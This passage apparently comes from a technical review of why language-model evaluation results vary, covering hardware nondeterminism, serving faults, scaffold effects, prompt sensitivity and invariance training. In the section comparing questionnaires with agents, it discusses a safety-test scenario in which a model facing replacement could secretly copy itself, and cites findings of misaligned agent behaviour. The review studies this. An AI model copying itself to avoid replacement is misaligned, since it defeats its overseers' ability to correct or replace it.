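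*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the new kernels slow matrix multiplication by about 20% and still give different results on different GPU designs. It proposes building all the arithmetic from one standard operation that every design rounds in the same way.

### How one token redirects an answer

These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a model answered the same question on two set-ups. At one point, the first set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At a temperature of 0, the two answers therefore diverged at this word, and the rest could also differ because every later token depends on the text before it.

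The total variation distance between these two sets of probabilities is only about 0.03. If the software sampled at a temperature of 1, a tester would hardly notice the difference at this token. At a temperature of 0, which testers often choose to get rid of noise, the distance between their outputs is 1, because the two set-ups never pick the same word.

Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. This table shows how much the results varied between set-ups on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The first two models write out long reasoning before they answer.

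| Model | Standard deviation of accuracy, BF16 (points) | FP16 (points) | FP32 (points) | Average standard deviation of answer length, BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 119 |

The reasoning models varied more, probably because their longer answers contain more points where two tokens are almost equally likely. FP16, which also uses 16 bits but rounds less coarsely than BF16, usually reduced the variation, and FP32 eliminated it on this test.

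The 9 points amount to less than three problems out of 30. If a model's success on each problem were a coin toss, the standard deviation would also be about 9 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation in BF16 was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for all four models. The serving stack therefore seems to act much like random sampling, and its effect on an average score shrinks as the number of questions grows. A tester would need far more than 30 problems to find out whether one set-up is consistently better than another.

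Yuan and colleagues recommend running a test several times with random sampling and reporting the average with error bars. For a single run at a temperature of 0, they recommend 32-bit precision (FP32). They also wrote a program, LayerCast, that stores weights in 16 bits to save memory but calculates in 32 bits.

Compressing a model's weights by storing them in fewer bits changes the function the model computes, so it could shift answers consistently in one direction, whereas a new order of addition only adds noise. Companies usually judge compression by average scores. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes compressing the model's stored record of the text so far to 4 bits per number, with only marginal loss of performance. As with prompt templates, a stable average could still hide many changed answers.

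### Faults and differences between providers

Faults in the serving stack can also make a model's answers worse. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

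One of them sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. On Amazon's Bedrock service the share peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first message, so some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

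A wrong setting on the TPU servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

The last fault came from an attempt to fix a precision problem. Some steps on the TPUs ran in 16 bits and others in 32, so they could produce different rankings of the tokens, and the software sometimes dropped the most likely one. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a bug in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens. At certain batch sizes, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether it failed could also depend on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

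Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and partly because the evaluations were noisy. Sending the same prompts to every platform and comparing the distributions of answers might have revealed the faults earlier. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

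Test results can also depend on which company passes on the request. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro through three services. The scoring software could not find an answer in 3.0% of multiple-choice responses from OpenRouter, an independent service, compared with 0.6% from each of Google's own two services. OpenRouter's responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, which probably cut some of them off. Gringras counted responses as unsafe if the software found no answer, so the effect of a length limit could be mistaken for a flaw in the model. Gringras also excluded 2,000 responses to a sycophancy test because they turned out to come from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

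### One model in eight scaffold configurations

A scaffold affects much more than rounding, since it supplies the model's instructions and tools. DeepSeek tested V4.1-Flash in eight configurations from six scaffold families, with the same weights, tasks and sampling settings. DeepSWE measures how many software engineering tasks an agent completes, and Terminal-Bench does the same for command-line tasks.

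| Scaffold | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

Across the eight scaffolds, the best and worst scores differ by 8.7 points on DeepSWE and 6.5 on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek also tested four versions of Claude Code, whose scores differed by at most 1.4 points on DeepSWE and 1.1 on Terminal-Bench. If the differences between versions were all due to chance, the best and worst of eight equally good scaffolds would typically differ by about 2 points on either benchmark, so most of the gap between scaffolds must be real.

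*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* concludes that the model's abilities transfer well between scaffolds. This is fair in that no scaffold made the model fail, but the scaffold mattered about as much as reasoning effort. Raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 added 8.2 points on each benchmark and required about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

Gaps of this size can also change which model appears better. In the main comparison, DeepSeek's model scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 (74.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (73.0%). With OpenCode, it would have been behind Kimi K3 (67.5%). The main comparison uses the scaffold in which DeepSeek's model scored best on each benchmark, although for DeepSWE that scaffold, mini-SWE, is also the official set-up. The other models might also have scored higher or lower in a different scaffold.

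Mini-SWE and the Minimal harness, the two scaffolds with the highest scores on both benchmarks, give the model only one tool, which runs commands. The Standard harness starts with 26 tools. For these tasks, the extra tools may have been more of a distraction than a help, but the scaffolds differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Larger gaps on general tasks

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that involve browsing the web and reading files. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second uses the same model as a planner, an actor and a rater that checks progress. The third has the model write a complete plan before it gets any tools. Starace gave each of five models three attempts at each question.

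On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's scores with its best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points after Starace removed attempts affected by a software defect. The gap was 14 points when those attempts were counted as wrong. The true gap is uncertain because the defect affected the two structured scaffolds more often, and the questions that remained may be easier or harder than those removed. The gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points.

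Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, which would make sense if a good scaffold mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses. The results did not support this on the harder questions, where the strongest Claude model gained the most from structure. However, the ReAct scaffold had a web browser and the other two had a search tool instead, so some of the gap may be due to the tools and not to how the scaffolds organised the work.

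### Whether scaffolds agree on which model is better

In October 2026, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked whether different scaffolds would rank the same models in the same order. They used results from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 54 models, 13 scaffolds and about 30,000 attempts at tasks. They split the variation in these results into parts. Let *M* be the variance between models' overall abilities, *T* the variance that arises because models are good at different tasks, *C* the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and *R* the remaining variance. For a benchmark with *n* tasks, their inter-scaffold reliability is

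*ρ* = (*M* + *T*/*n*) / (*M* + *T*/*n* + *C* + *R*/*n*).

*ρ* is the expected correlation between the models' results in two randomly chosen scaffolds. A scaffold that helps every model equally does not lower *ρ*, because the order of the models stays the same. As the number of tasks grows, *ρ* approaches *M* / (*M* + *C*). Even with a very large number of tasks, *ρ* is only about 0.5 if models differ as much in how well they suit a scaffold (*C*) as in overall ability (*M*).

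The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. On Online-Mind2Web, changing the scaffold could produce an almost unrelated ranking of the models. But most benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, so these estimates are rough. The 95% intervals are 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. A low value can also mean that the models are close in ability, so even small scaffold effects can change their order.

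Hardy and colleagues also estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks models regardless of scaffold. On Online-Mind2Web, even an unlimited number of tasks would raise that reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing each model in more scaffolds would improve it more. The benchmarks were much better at ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, with reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994. A leaderboard can therefore help people choose a complete agent even if it is a poor guide to which model is better.

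Scaffolds also affected which tasks an agent solved, even when its overall score stayed about the same. Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varied more between scaffolds than between models.

A scaffold can even perform so much of a task that the choice of model makes no difference to the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined their own benchmark, in which an agent has to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Two leading models both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, which were the skills the benchmark was meant to test. The scoring also gave invented records the same score as correct ones. After Zhang and colleagues left the decisions to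 the models and compared the records with the true ones, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for two open models.

A less extreme version of the problem occurs in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. Switching between its four built-in scaffolds changed the same model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changed the ranking of models.

### From questionnaires to agents

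Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are a poor guide to what the same model does as an agent. Relying on the answers assumes that they carry over to the model's behaviour in real situations when it runs inside a scaffold, an assumption the paper calls scaffold-generalization. The paper compares this with personality questionnaires, which are useful only if people who score as extraverted also behave that way.

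They list four differences between answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent: the inputs, the possible outputs, the interaction with an environment, and the processing inside the system. Their main example is a model that works at an AI company and is about to be replaced by a version with more safety training. In a questionnaire, the model is told this outright, told that it could secretly copy itself, and asked whether it would. A real agent might instead receive lunch plans, office gossip, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade. It would have to work out for itself that the upgrade affected it and that it could copy itself. It could also do almost anything a person can do with a computer, rather than only answer "yes" or "no".

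This argument is a good reason to expect differences, but it cannot show how large they are. An agent might behave worse than its answers suggest, or it might never generate the harmful option that the questionnaire offers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is preliminary and the question remains open.

Gringras tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, on four safety benchmarks. These test for social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy, and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The models answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds. Gringras ran 62,808 trials and analysed 60,112 of them.

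Averaged over all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe. The share was 75.1% in a ReAct scaffold and 75.0% in a scaffold where a second copy of the model criticised the first answer. The intervals for both differences from direct answering lay entirely within the tolerance of 2 percentage points that Gringras had set in advance.

The remaining scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the share to 68.6%. In this scaffold, the model splits a question into parts, answers the parts in separate calls, and combines the answers in a final call. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but the split usually removed the options. In a sample of recorded runs, only 8 of 423 inputs to the separate calls contained any sign of the options.

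Gringras tested how much this mattered by putting the options back into every call for 200 questions. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6's safe answers had fallen from 189 to 157, and restoring the options brought them back up to 186. GPT-5.2 fell from 176 to 146 and recovered to 158, while Llama 4 fell from 158 to 143 and did not recover at all. Losing the options therefore seems to explain most of the fall for some models but not for others. The new version also told the model to consider the options, and that instruction may itself have helped.

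A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.7% with options and 53.3% without, and the share of unbiased answers was 94.3% with options and 99.2% without. Some of this difference may come from scoring, because software extracted the multiple-choice answers while a model judge marked the open-ended ones. Within each format, the scaffold made almost no difference as long as every call included the whole question. On the multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold. On the open-ended questions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without.

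Scaffold effects were small on average once the format was the same, but not for every model or benchmark. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the overall score by only 0.4 points, but the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4.

The scaffold with a critic left the questions intact, but it also had a large effect that doesn't show in the averages. Some of the bias questions describe two people without saying which one did something, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Others give the answer in the text. With the critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the first kind but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the second. The critic's instructions to look for bias probably made the models too likely to answer that nobody can tell. In a further experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and strengthened only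 the instructions to check for bias. Accuracy on the bias questions fell by between 1 point (Opus 4.6) and 23 points (Mistral Large 2) from the weakest instructions to the strongest.

None of this contradicts Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, because Gringras put questionnaires inside scaffolds. The models still read short descriptions and gave answers that had no consequences. The ReAct scaffold offered only a calculator, a text search and a notepad, and the models used a tool in about a quarter of their responses. Starace's tasks required web searches and file reading, which may be why the scaffold mattered more for them.

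Gringras also cites research by MacDiarmid and colleagues that supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's concern. In that research, safety training did not prevent misaligned behaviour when a model moved from chat to agent tasks. A direct test of scaffold-generalization would give the same model the same dilemma as a question and as a real task with tools. The tester would count the answer "I would copy myself" and an actual attempt to copy as the same outcome, and compare how often it occurred in each version. Both versions would have to present the facts equally clearly, because an agent that never noticed the upgrade would not have made a choice about it.

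### When a scaffold is incidental

Whether a scaffold counts as incidental depends on what the tester wants to know. A company choosing a coding agent will use the model and scaffold together, so the scaffold is part of the system under test. A researcher who says that one model is more capable or more honest than another is making a claim about models, so the result should hold across a range of reasonable scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues recommend testing the same models in several. Zhang and colleagues add that, for such claims, the model must actually make the decisions the benchmark is supposed to measure.

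Even for a claim about models, some differences between scaffolds justify different behaviour. A web browser lets a model find facts it otherwise couldn't. Adding a critic told to look for bias changes the instructions, and requiring human approval before each payment changes what the agent may do. Renaming a tool or changing the layout of its results doesn't change the model's information, instructions or permissions, so behaviour should stay the same. It mostly did when Järviniemi and colleagues renamed the tags around a model's reasoning.

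A change can be incidental for the whole system but not for the model inside it. Under map-reduce, a call that never sees the answer options receives a different question, so its different answer is not a failure of invariance. But the user sent the same question to the same product and has no reason to want a more biased answer because the software split the question up. A developer who adds such a step therefore needs to repeat the safety tests on the complete system, even if the weights haven't changed.

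## Why wording affects models and how far training removes the effect

Rewording a prompt almost surely changes a language model's internal state, but that does not explain why the answer so often changes too. Researchers have proposed several causes, some better supported than others. Much of the evidence is correlational, for example between how common a prompt's wording is and how well the prompt works. Stronger evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change one thing in the prompt, the model or its training and see whether the behaviour changes. An intervention can show that something is a cause, though it may not show how the cause works.

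### Familiar and specific wording

A model learns from text, so it may respond better to wording that resembles its training data. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022) proposed that a prompt works better the more often it appears in the data in some form. Counting exact matches could not test this, because only 9 of 108 prompts for one task appeared word for word in the training data of the model OPT. The paper instead used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model, and predicted that prompts with lower perplexity would perform better on average. Such a correlation would not show that familiar wording causes the improvement, since prompts with lower perplexity may also be clearer or better written.

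In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, ten times with common words and ten times with rare ones. They paired the version with the most common words with the version with the rarest, and kept 738 pairs that three annotators all judged to have the same meaning as the original. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher with common words for each of three models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 71.5% with common words and 63.6% with rare ones.

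This experiment shows that word choice affected accuracy, but not that word frequency in the training data was the reason. GPT-4o-mini was asked for "less common, more complex words", and complex words may make a problem harder for any reader. Lu and colleagues also estimated frequency from public word lists, because the training data are secret. Their score for a sentence is the geometric mean of its words' frequencies, so scrambling the sentence doesn't change its score. The accuracies are also suspiciously low. Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model than DeepSeek-V3, scored 93% on GSM8K in Faghih and colleagues' tests.

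Vagueness may be another cause. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, used one model to write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, a second to respond to all 132,000 originals and variants, and a third to score the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had less variation in score between variants, and this relationship accounted for 70% of the variation in the averages. The stable, high-scoring instructions more often contained technical terms such as "algorithm" and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast".

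Much of the relationship that Xie and colleagues call a scaling law could result from how averages and standard deviations are calculated. If ten responses score 95 and one scores 30, that one failure lowers the average from 95 to 89 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 19. Some of the prompt variants were also not equivalent, since one rewriting strategy deliberately made the instruction ambiguous. Xie and colleagues also tested a program that adds technical terms and explicit directions to prompts, which cut the variation in scores on coding tasks by 40.7%. However, an addition such as "format as bullet points" introduces a new requirement, so the program changed the task as well as making it clearer.

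### Shared representations of the task

Another proposal is that equivalent prompts trigger the same process inside a model, but some trigger it too weakly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, studied this in 13 models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy differed greatly between prompts, for example by up to a factor of four when the task was to give the opposite of a word.

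Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. To interpret a head, they converted its output into the words it makes more likely. For the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", one head's output corresponded to "cities" and "towns", which describe the task rather than answer it. They call such heads lexical task heads. The outputs of other heads, which they call retrieval heads, corresponded to the answer, "Tokyo".

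The same lexical task head also produced "cities" for a prompt that contained only examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Across 17 simple tasks, prompts with instructions and prompts with examples shared 73% of these heads on average. The criterion for counting a head was generous, though. A head qualified if, for at least 10% of the prompts, one of its top ten words was on a list of words describing the task.

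Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and more strongly. Adding examples to a prompt tended to raise activation and accuracy, and the two were positively correlated in 14 of the 17 tasks. These are correlations, so weak activation could be a side effect of whatever made the prompt fail.

Yang and colleagues therefore recorded the heads' average activity on full prompts and copied it into the model while it processed a bare prompt such as "Japan". The model then named the capital more often, and it made little difference whether the activity came from prompts with instructions or with examples. Activity from prompts about Japan's currency did not have this effect. Copying in an amplified version of the activity also led the model to answer correctly on some prompts it had originally failed.

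So these heads help cause the answer. In some failures, a competing association seems to override the correct one. When asked which company makes the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, the model sometimes gives the film's title, *The Blues Brothers*, instead of "Dodge". But fixing a prompt by amplifying the signal does not prove that a weak signal caused the original failure, because a strong enough signal might overcome other faults too. The heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

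### How far apart equivalent prompts end up

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a mathematical function and ask how much its output can change between two equivalent prompts. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the model's internal states at some layer for the two prompts, each a long list of numbers, and let *y* be the correct next token. If the states are close together, a first-order Taylor approximation gives

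ln P(*y* | *h*₁) − ln P(*y* | *h*₀) ≈ ∇ ln P(*y* | *h*₀) · (*h*₁ − *h*₀).

The gradient ∇ lists how quickly the log probability changes as each number in *h*₀ changes. The dot means that one multiplies each of these rates by the corresponding difference between the states and adds up the results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this sum is at most

‖∇ ln P(*y* | *h*₀)‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖,

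the length of the gradient times the distance between the states. Suppose the gradient has length 0.1 and the states are 5 apart. The log probability can then change by at most 0.5, so a token with a probability of 40% could end up anywhere from 24% to 66%. It could also stay at 40%, if the difference between the states is at right angles to the gradient.

Liu and Chu measured these quantities in 11 models with up to 4 billion weights. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. An image classifier, by contrast, moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together over most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models move equivalent prompts apart, which makes different answers possible.

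The comparison is weaker than it looks. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu first scaled every state to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without this scaling. Internal states in language models usually get longer from layer to layer, so the distance between two of them can grow even if their directions become more alike. The approximation is also least reliable when the states are far apart, which is where Liu and Chu need it most. Finally, a high upper limit shows only that a large change is possible.

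In a causal test, they forced the two states to be equal at a chosen layer, and prompt sensitivity fell consistently. This confirms that the difference between the states matters, which is expected because the later layers work from these states. Their other evidence is correlational. Within each family, models with a higher limit also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, but each family had only two or three models.

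Liu and Chu's measurements of how far different changes to a prompt move the model's internal state are more useful to a tester. Changing the order of tokens in a template moved it more than replacing a word with a synonym. On open-ended requests, typing errors moved it most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then paraphrases. Liu and Chu suggest this is because typing errors change how the software splits words into tokens.

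### Interactions between words

A model's answer can stay the same while the way it depends on the question changes. In August 2026, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured this in 50 open models by hiding words from the model. Let *v*(*T*) be the log-odds of the correct answer when only the words in the set *T* are visible. The interaction of a set of words *S* is

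*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) *v*(*T*),

where the sum runs over all subsets *T* of *S*, and |*S*| is the number of words in *S*. For the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner, this is *v*(both words) − *v*("green") − *v*("hand") + *v*(neither). If these values are 1.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the interaction is 1.2, the part of the effect that appears only when both words are present.

Qin and colleagues compared interactions under templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" hardly affected the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" (0.62 and 0.61). But the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model's answer changed from right to wrong. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important interactions at least halved,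 at least doubled or changed sign.

Their sensitivity score is the average relative change in the important interactions. For an interaction that changes from *a* to *b*, the relative change is |*a* − *b*| divided by the average of |*a*| and |*b*|. The score can range from 0 to 2, and the models scored between 1.27 (Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct) and 1.75 (Mistral 7B). These scores exaggerate the problem, because any change of sign counts as the maximum. An interaction that changes from 0.11 to −0.01 scores 2, the same as one that changes from 1 to −1.

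Interactions between few words were more stable than interactions between many, perhaps partly because interactions between more words combine more of the model's outputs. An interaction between two words combines four outputs, while one between eight words combines 256. If a new template shifts each output by a small independent amount, the standard deviation of the resulting shift is eight times as large for the eight-word interaction as for the two-word one. The interactions always add up to the model's output, but this is true of any function, so they describe the output and need not correspond to steps inside the model.

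### Size, tuning and architecture

Qin and colleagues used the score to compare kinds of models. Almost all instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than their base models, and within each series, larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, were more sensitive than dense models, which use all of them, even when the two used a similar number of weights per token. Qin and colleagues hypothesize that a new template may send the same question to different experts. In all these comparisons, the gain in stability was mainly in interactions between small numbers of words.

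These comparisons do not isolate the cause, because the finished models may also differ in training data and methods. Adding solved examples to the prompt avoids this problem because it leaves the weights unchanged. One example lowered sensitivity considerably in every model tested, and further examples usually helped less. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that additional examples activate the lexical task heads more strongly.

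Other results contradict the idea that larger and more thoroughly trained models are less sensitive to wording. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on questions for which the prompt contradicted a fact learned in training, such as a country's capital. How often models followed the prompt varied across five phrasings of the question. The difference between phrasings was 6.6 to 16.4 percentage points in the old GPT-2 models and much larger in modern models of every family. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites research by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation of scores across prompts rose slightly with size, from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

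The studies measure different things. Qin and colleagues mainly changed the formatting of questions that have one correct answer. By contrast, when a prompt contradicts a known fact, the model has to infer whether the user wants the true answer or the one in the prompt, and a newer model may be more likely to treat the phrasing as evidence of which.

Isolating the effect of tuning requires testing the same model before and after it. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using a single wording of the instruction, then measured how much performance varied across other wordings. Before this training, Qwen 3 8B was much less sensitive to wording than Qwen 3 1.7B. Training reduced sensitivity by 54% to 71% in the 1.7B and 4B models but caused no reliable change in the 8B model.

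For the 8B model, the result depended on which instruction Choi used in training. The difference between two training instructions was statistically reliable and had the same direction in all three repetitions. However, the instructions were not quite equivalent, because one required only that the passage answer the query, while the other required a direct and substantial answer.

The conclusion also depended on the scoring method. On a second task, matching products to searches, training seemed to make Qwen 3 8B more sensitive when it wrote its answer freely, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels. Badly formatted answers cannot explain the difference, because more than 99.8% of the free answers contained a valid label.

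### Three ways to train for invariance

The simplest remedy is to train on many templates for each dataset. Ordinary instruction tuning may use only one, so the model can learn to rely on that template's details. Using several varies those details while keeping the correct answer the same.

A second method, PPCL, also penalises the model for giving different answers to equivalent prompts. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

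*L* = *λ*₁*L*(original) + *λ*₂*L*(paraphrase) + *λ*₃ JSD(*P*, *Q*).

The first two terms are the usual penalties for giving the correct response a low probability, one for each wording. *P* and *Q* are the model's output distributions for the two wordings, and the weights *λ* set the balance between the terms. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With *M* as the average of *P* and *Q*, it is

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*M*).

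The divergence is 0 when the distributions are equal and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. If the model says "yes" with 90% probability under one wording and 50% under the other, the divergence is 0.10. A model that gave the same answer to every question would also have a divergence of 0, so the loss needs the other two terms to keep the answers correct.

CoIN adds a term to the usual loss that acts on the model's internal states instead of its outputs. The term pulls together the states for prompts that mean the same thing and pushes apart the states for prompts that look alike but mean different things. This could help because models by default group prompts by shared words instead of shared meaning, according to research by Aissi and colleagues cited in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*.

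### How well these methods work

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared the methods under the same conditions. They trained four base models on 48 datasets: Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They then tested the models on 11 other datasets, which contained types of tasks absent from training. The templates included paraphrases and changes of structure. They checked the templates by hand and removed those that changed the type of task.

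Training adjusts the weights after each small group of examples, called a batch. Besides PPCL, CoIN and ordinary training with a single template, Sadrieh and Štefánik tried three ways of distributing templates among batches: shuffling everything, putting all the templates for an example into the same batch, and using only one template per batch.

Training on multiple templates generally helped, especially for the small models. With one template per batch, the score under the worst template rose from 0.210 to 0.363 for the small Llama model and from 0.308 to 0.449 for the small Qwen model. But several of the methods lowered the worst score for Llama 3.1 8B. Across the methods, the gap between the best and worst templates still reached 40% to 57% of performance, which is 0.24 to 0.34 for a model that typically scores 0.6.

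PPCL and CoIN usually did no better than using one template per batch. The only clear exception on the main score was CoIN with Qwen 3 8B, which had the highest average. Even without training, Qwen 3 8B averaged 0.660 when the prompt contained four solved examples, better than single-template training (0.634) and close to the best multi-template result (0.673).

The main score was Rouge-L, a heuristic score based on the longest sequence of words that an answer and the reference share in the same order. Part of the remaining gap may therefore come from correct answers in different words. Most of the tasks called for a label or a short answer, where a few extra words can lower the score a lot. Sadrieh and Štefánik also scored models by whether they gave the correct option the highest probability. The conclusions were mostly the same, though PPCL did best on Llama 3.1 8B by this measure. A model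 judge would have been a better check. The gap also partly reflects chance, as any best-to-worst gap does.

### Why the extra training goals failed

PPCL and CoIN changed what they were designed to change, but only under conditions similar to training. At the tokens of the correct answer, which are part of the text during training, CoIN separated equivalent from merely similar prompts by 0.74 to 0.79 on its own measure, compared with at most 0.063 for the other methods. At the end of the prompt, where the model starts its own answer, CoIN's advantage shrank to at most 0.03 for the Qwen models and disappeared for the Llama models.

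PPCL gave both Llama models the most similar output distributions across templates on held-out examples from the training tasks. It lost this advantage on new kinds of tasks, where it was the worst of the multi-template methods for the small Llama model. On the training tasks, using several templates had already reduced the divergence to between a fifth and a half of what it was after single-template training, so PPCL could add little.

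Sadrieh and Štefánik also examined why putting all the templates for an example into one batch gave worse results. For each template, they calculated how training would change each weight. For 57% to 64% of the weights, some templates would raise the weight and others would lower it. In a shared batch, these opposing changes partly cancel out. According to Sadrieh's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, averaging the changes loses about a fifth of their total size.

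The 57% to 64% figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because a weight counts as soon as any two templates disagree about it. Five templates that pushed every weight up or down at random would disagree on about 94% of the weights. The proposed changes were fairly similar overall, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Putting templates into separate batches does not remove the disagreement, because their changes still affect the same weights one after another. Conflict within a batch may therefore be only part of the explanation.

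The thesis tests a more direct remedy. For each weight, the program checks whether most templates would increase or decrease it, then averages only the changes in that direction. This nearly halved the variation in scores on individual examples, with little loss of overall accuracy, but only when training updated all of a model's weights rather than just a small added set. Individual examples matter, according to the thesis, because on average 54% of the variation on an example came from the combination of that example and a particular template. A template that suits one question may therefore not suit the next, and choosing a single best template cannot remove this part of the variation.

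No model in these experiments had more than 8 billion weights, and Sadrieh and Štefánik did not tune the settings specific to CoIN, though tuning them might have improved its results. It is therefore uncertain how much of the gap would remain in a frontier model.

### Training for the variations that users produce

Training seems to work better when the test resembles it more closely. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended formats. They trained models on some questions and tested them on others. Before training, GLM4 9B answered 12.1% of the test questions correctly in all four formats. Training on all four raised this to 19.6%, while training on multiple-choice questions alone barely helped. Rewriting only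 about 30% of the training questions often achieved most of the gain.

Part of this gain comes from greater ability rather than greater consistency. Among questions the model could answer in at least one format, the share it answered in all four rose by 35%. The rest of the improvement came from questions it had previously failed in every format. The formats also differ in difficulty, since a model can guess a true-or-false answer correctly half the time but can rarely do so for an open-ended one.

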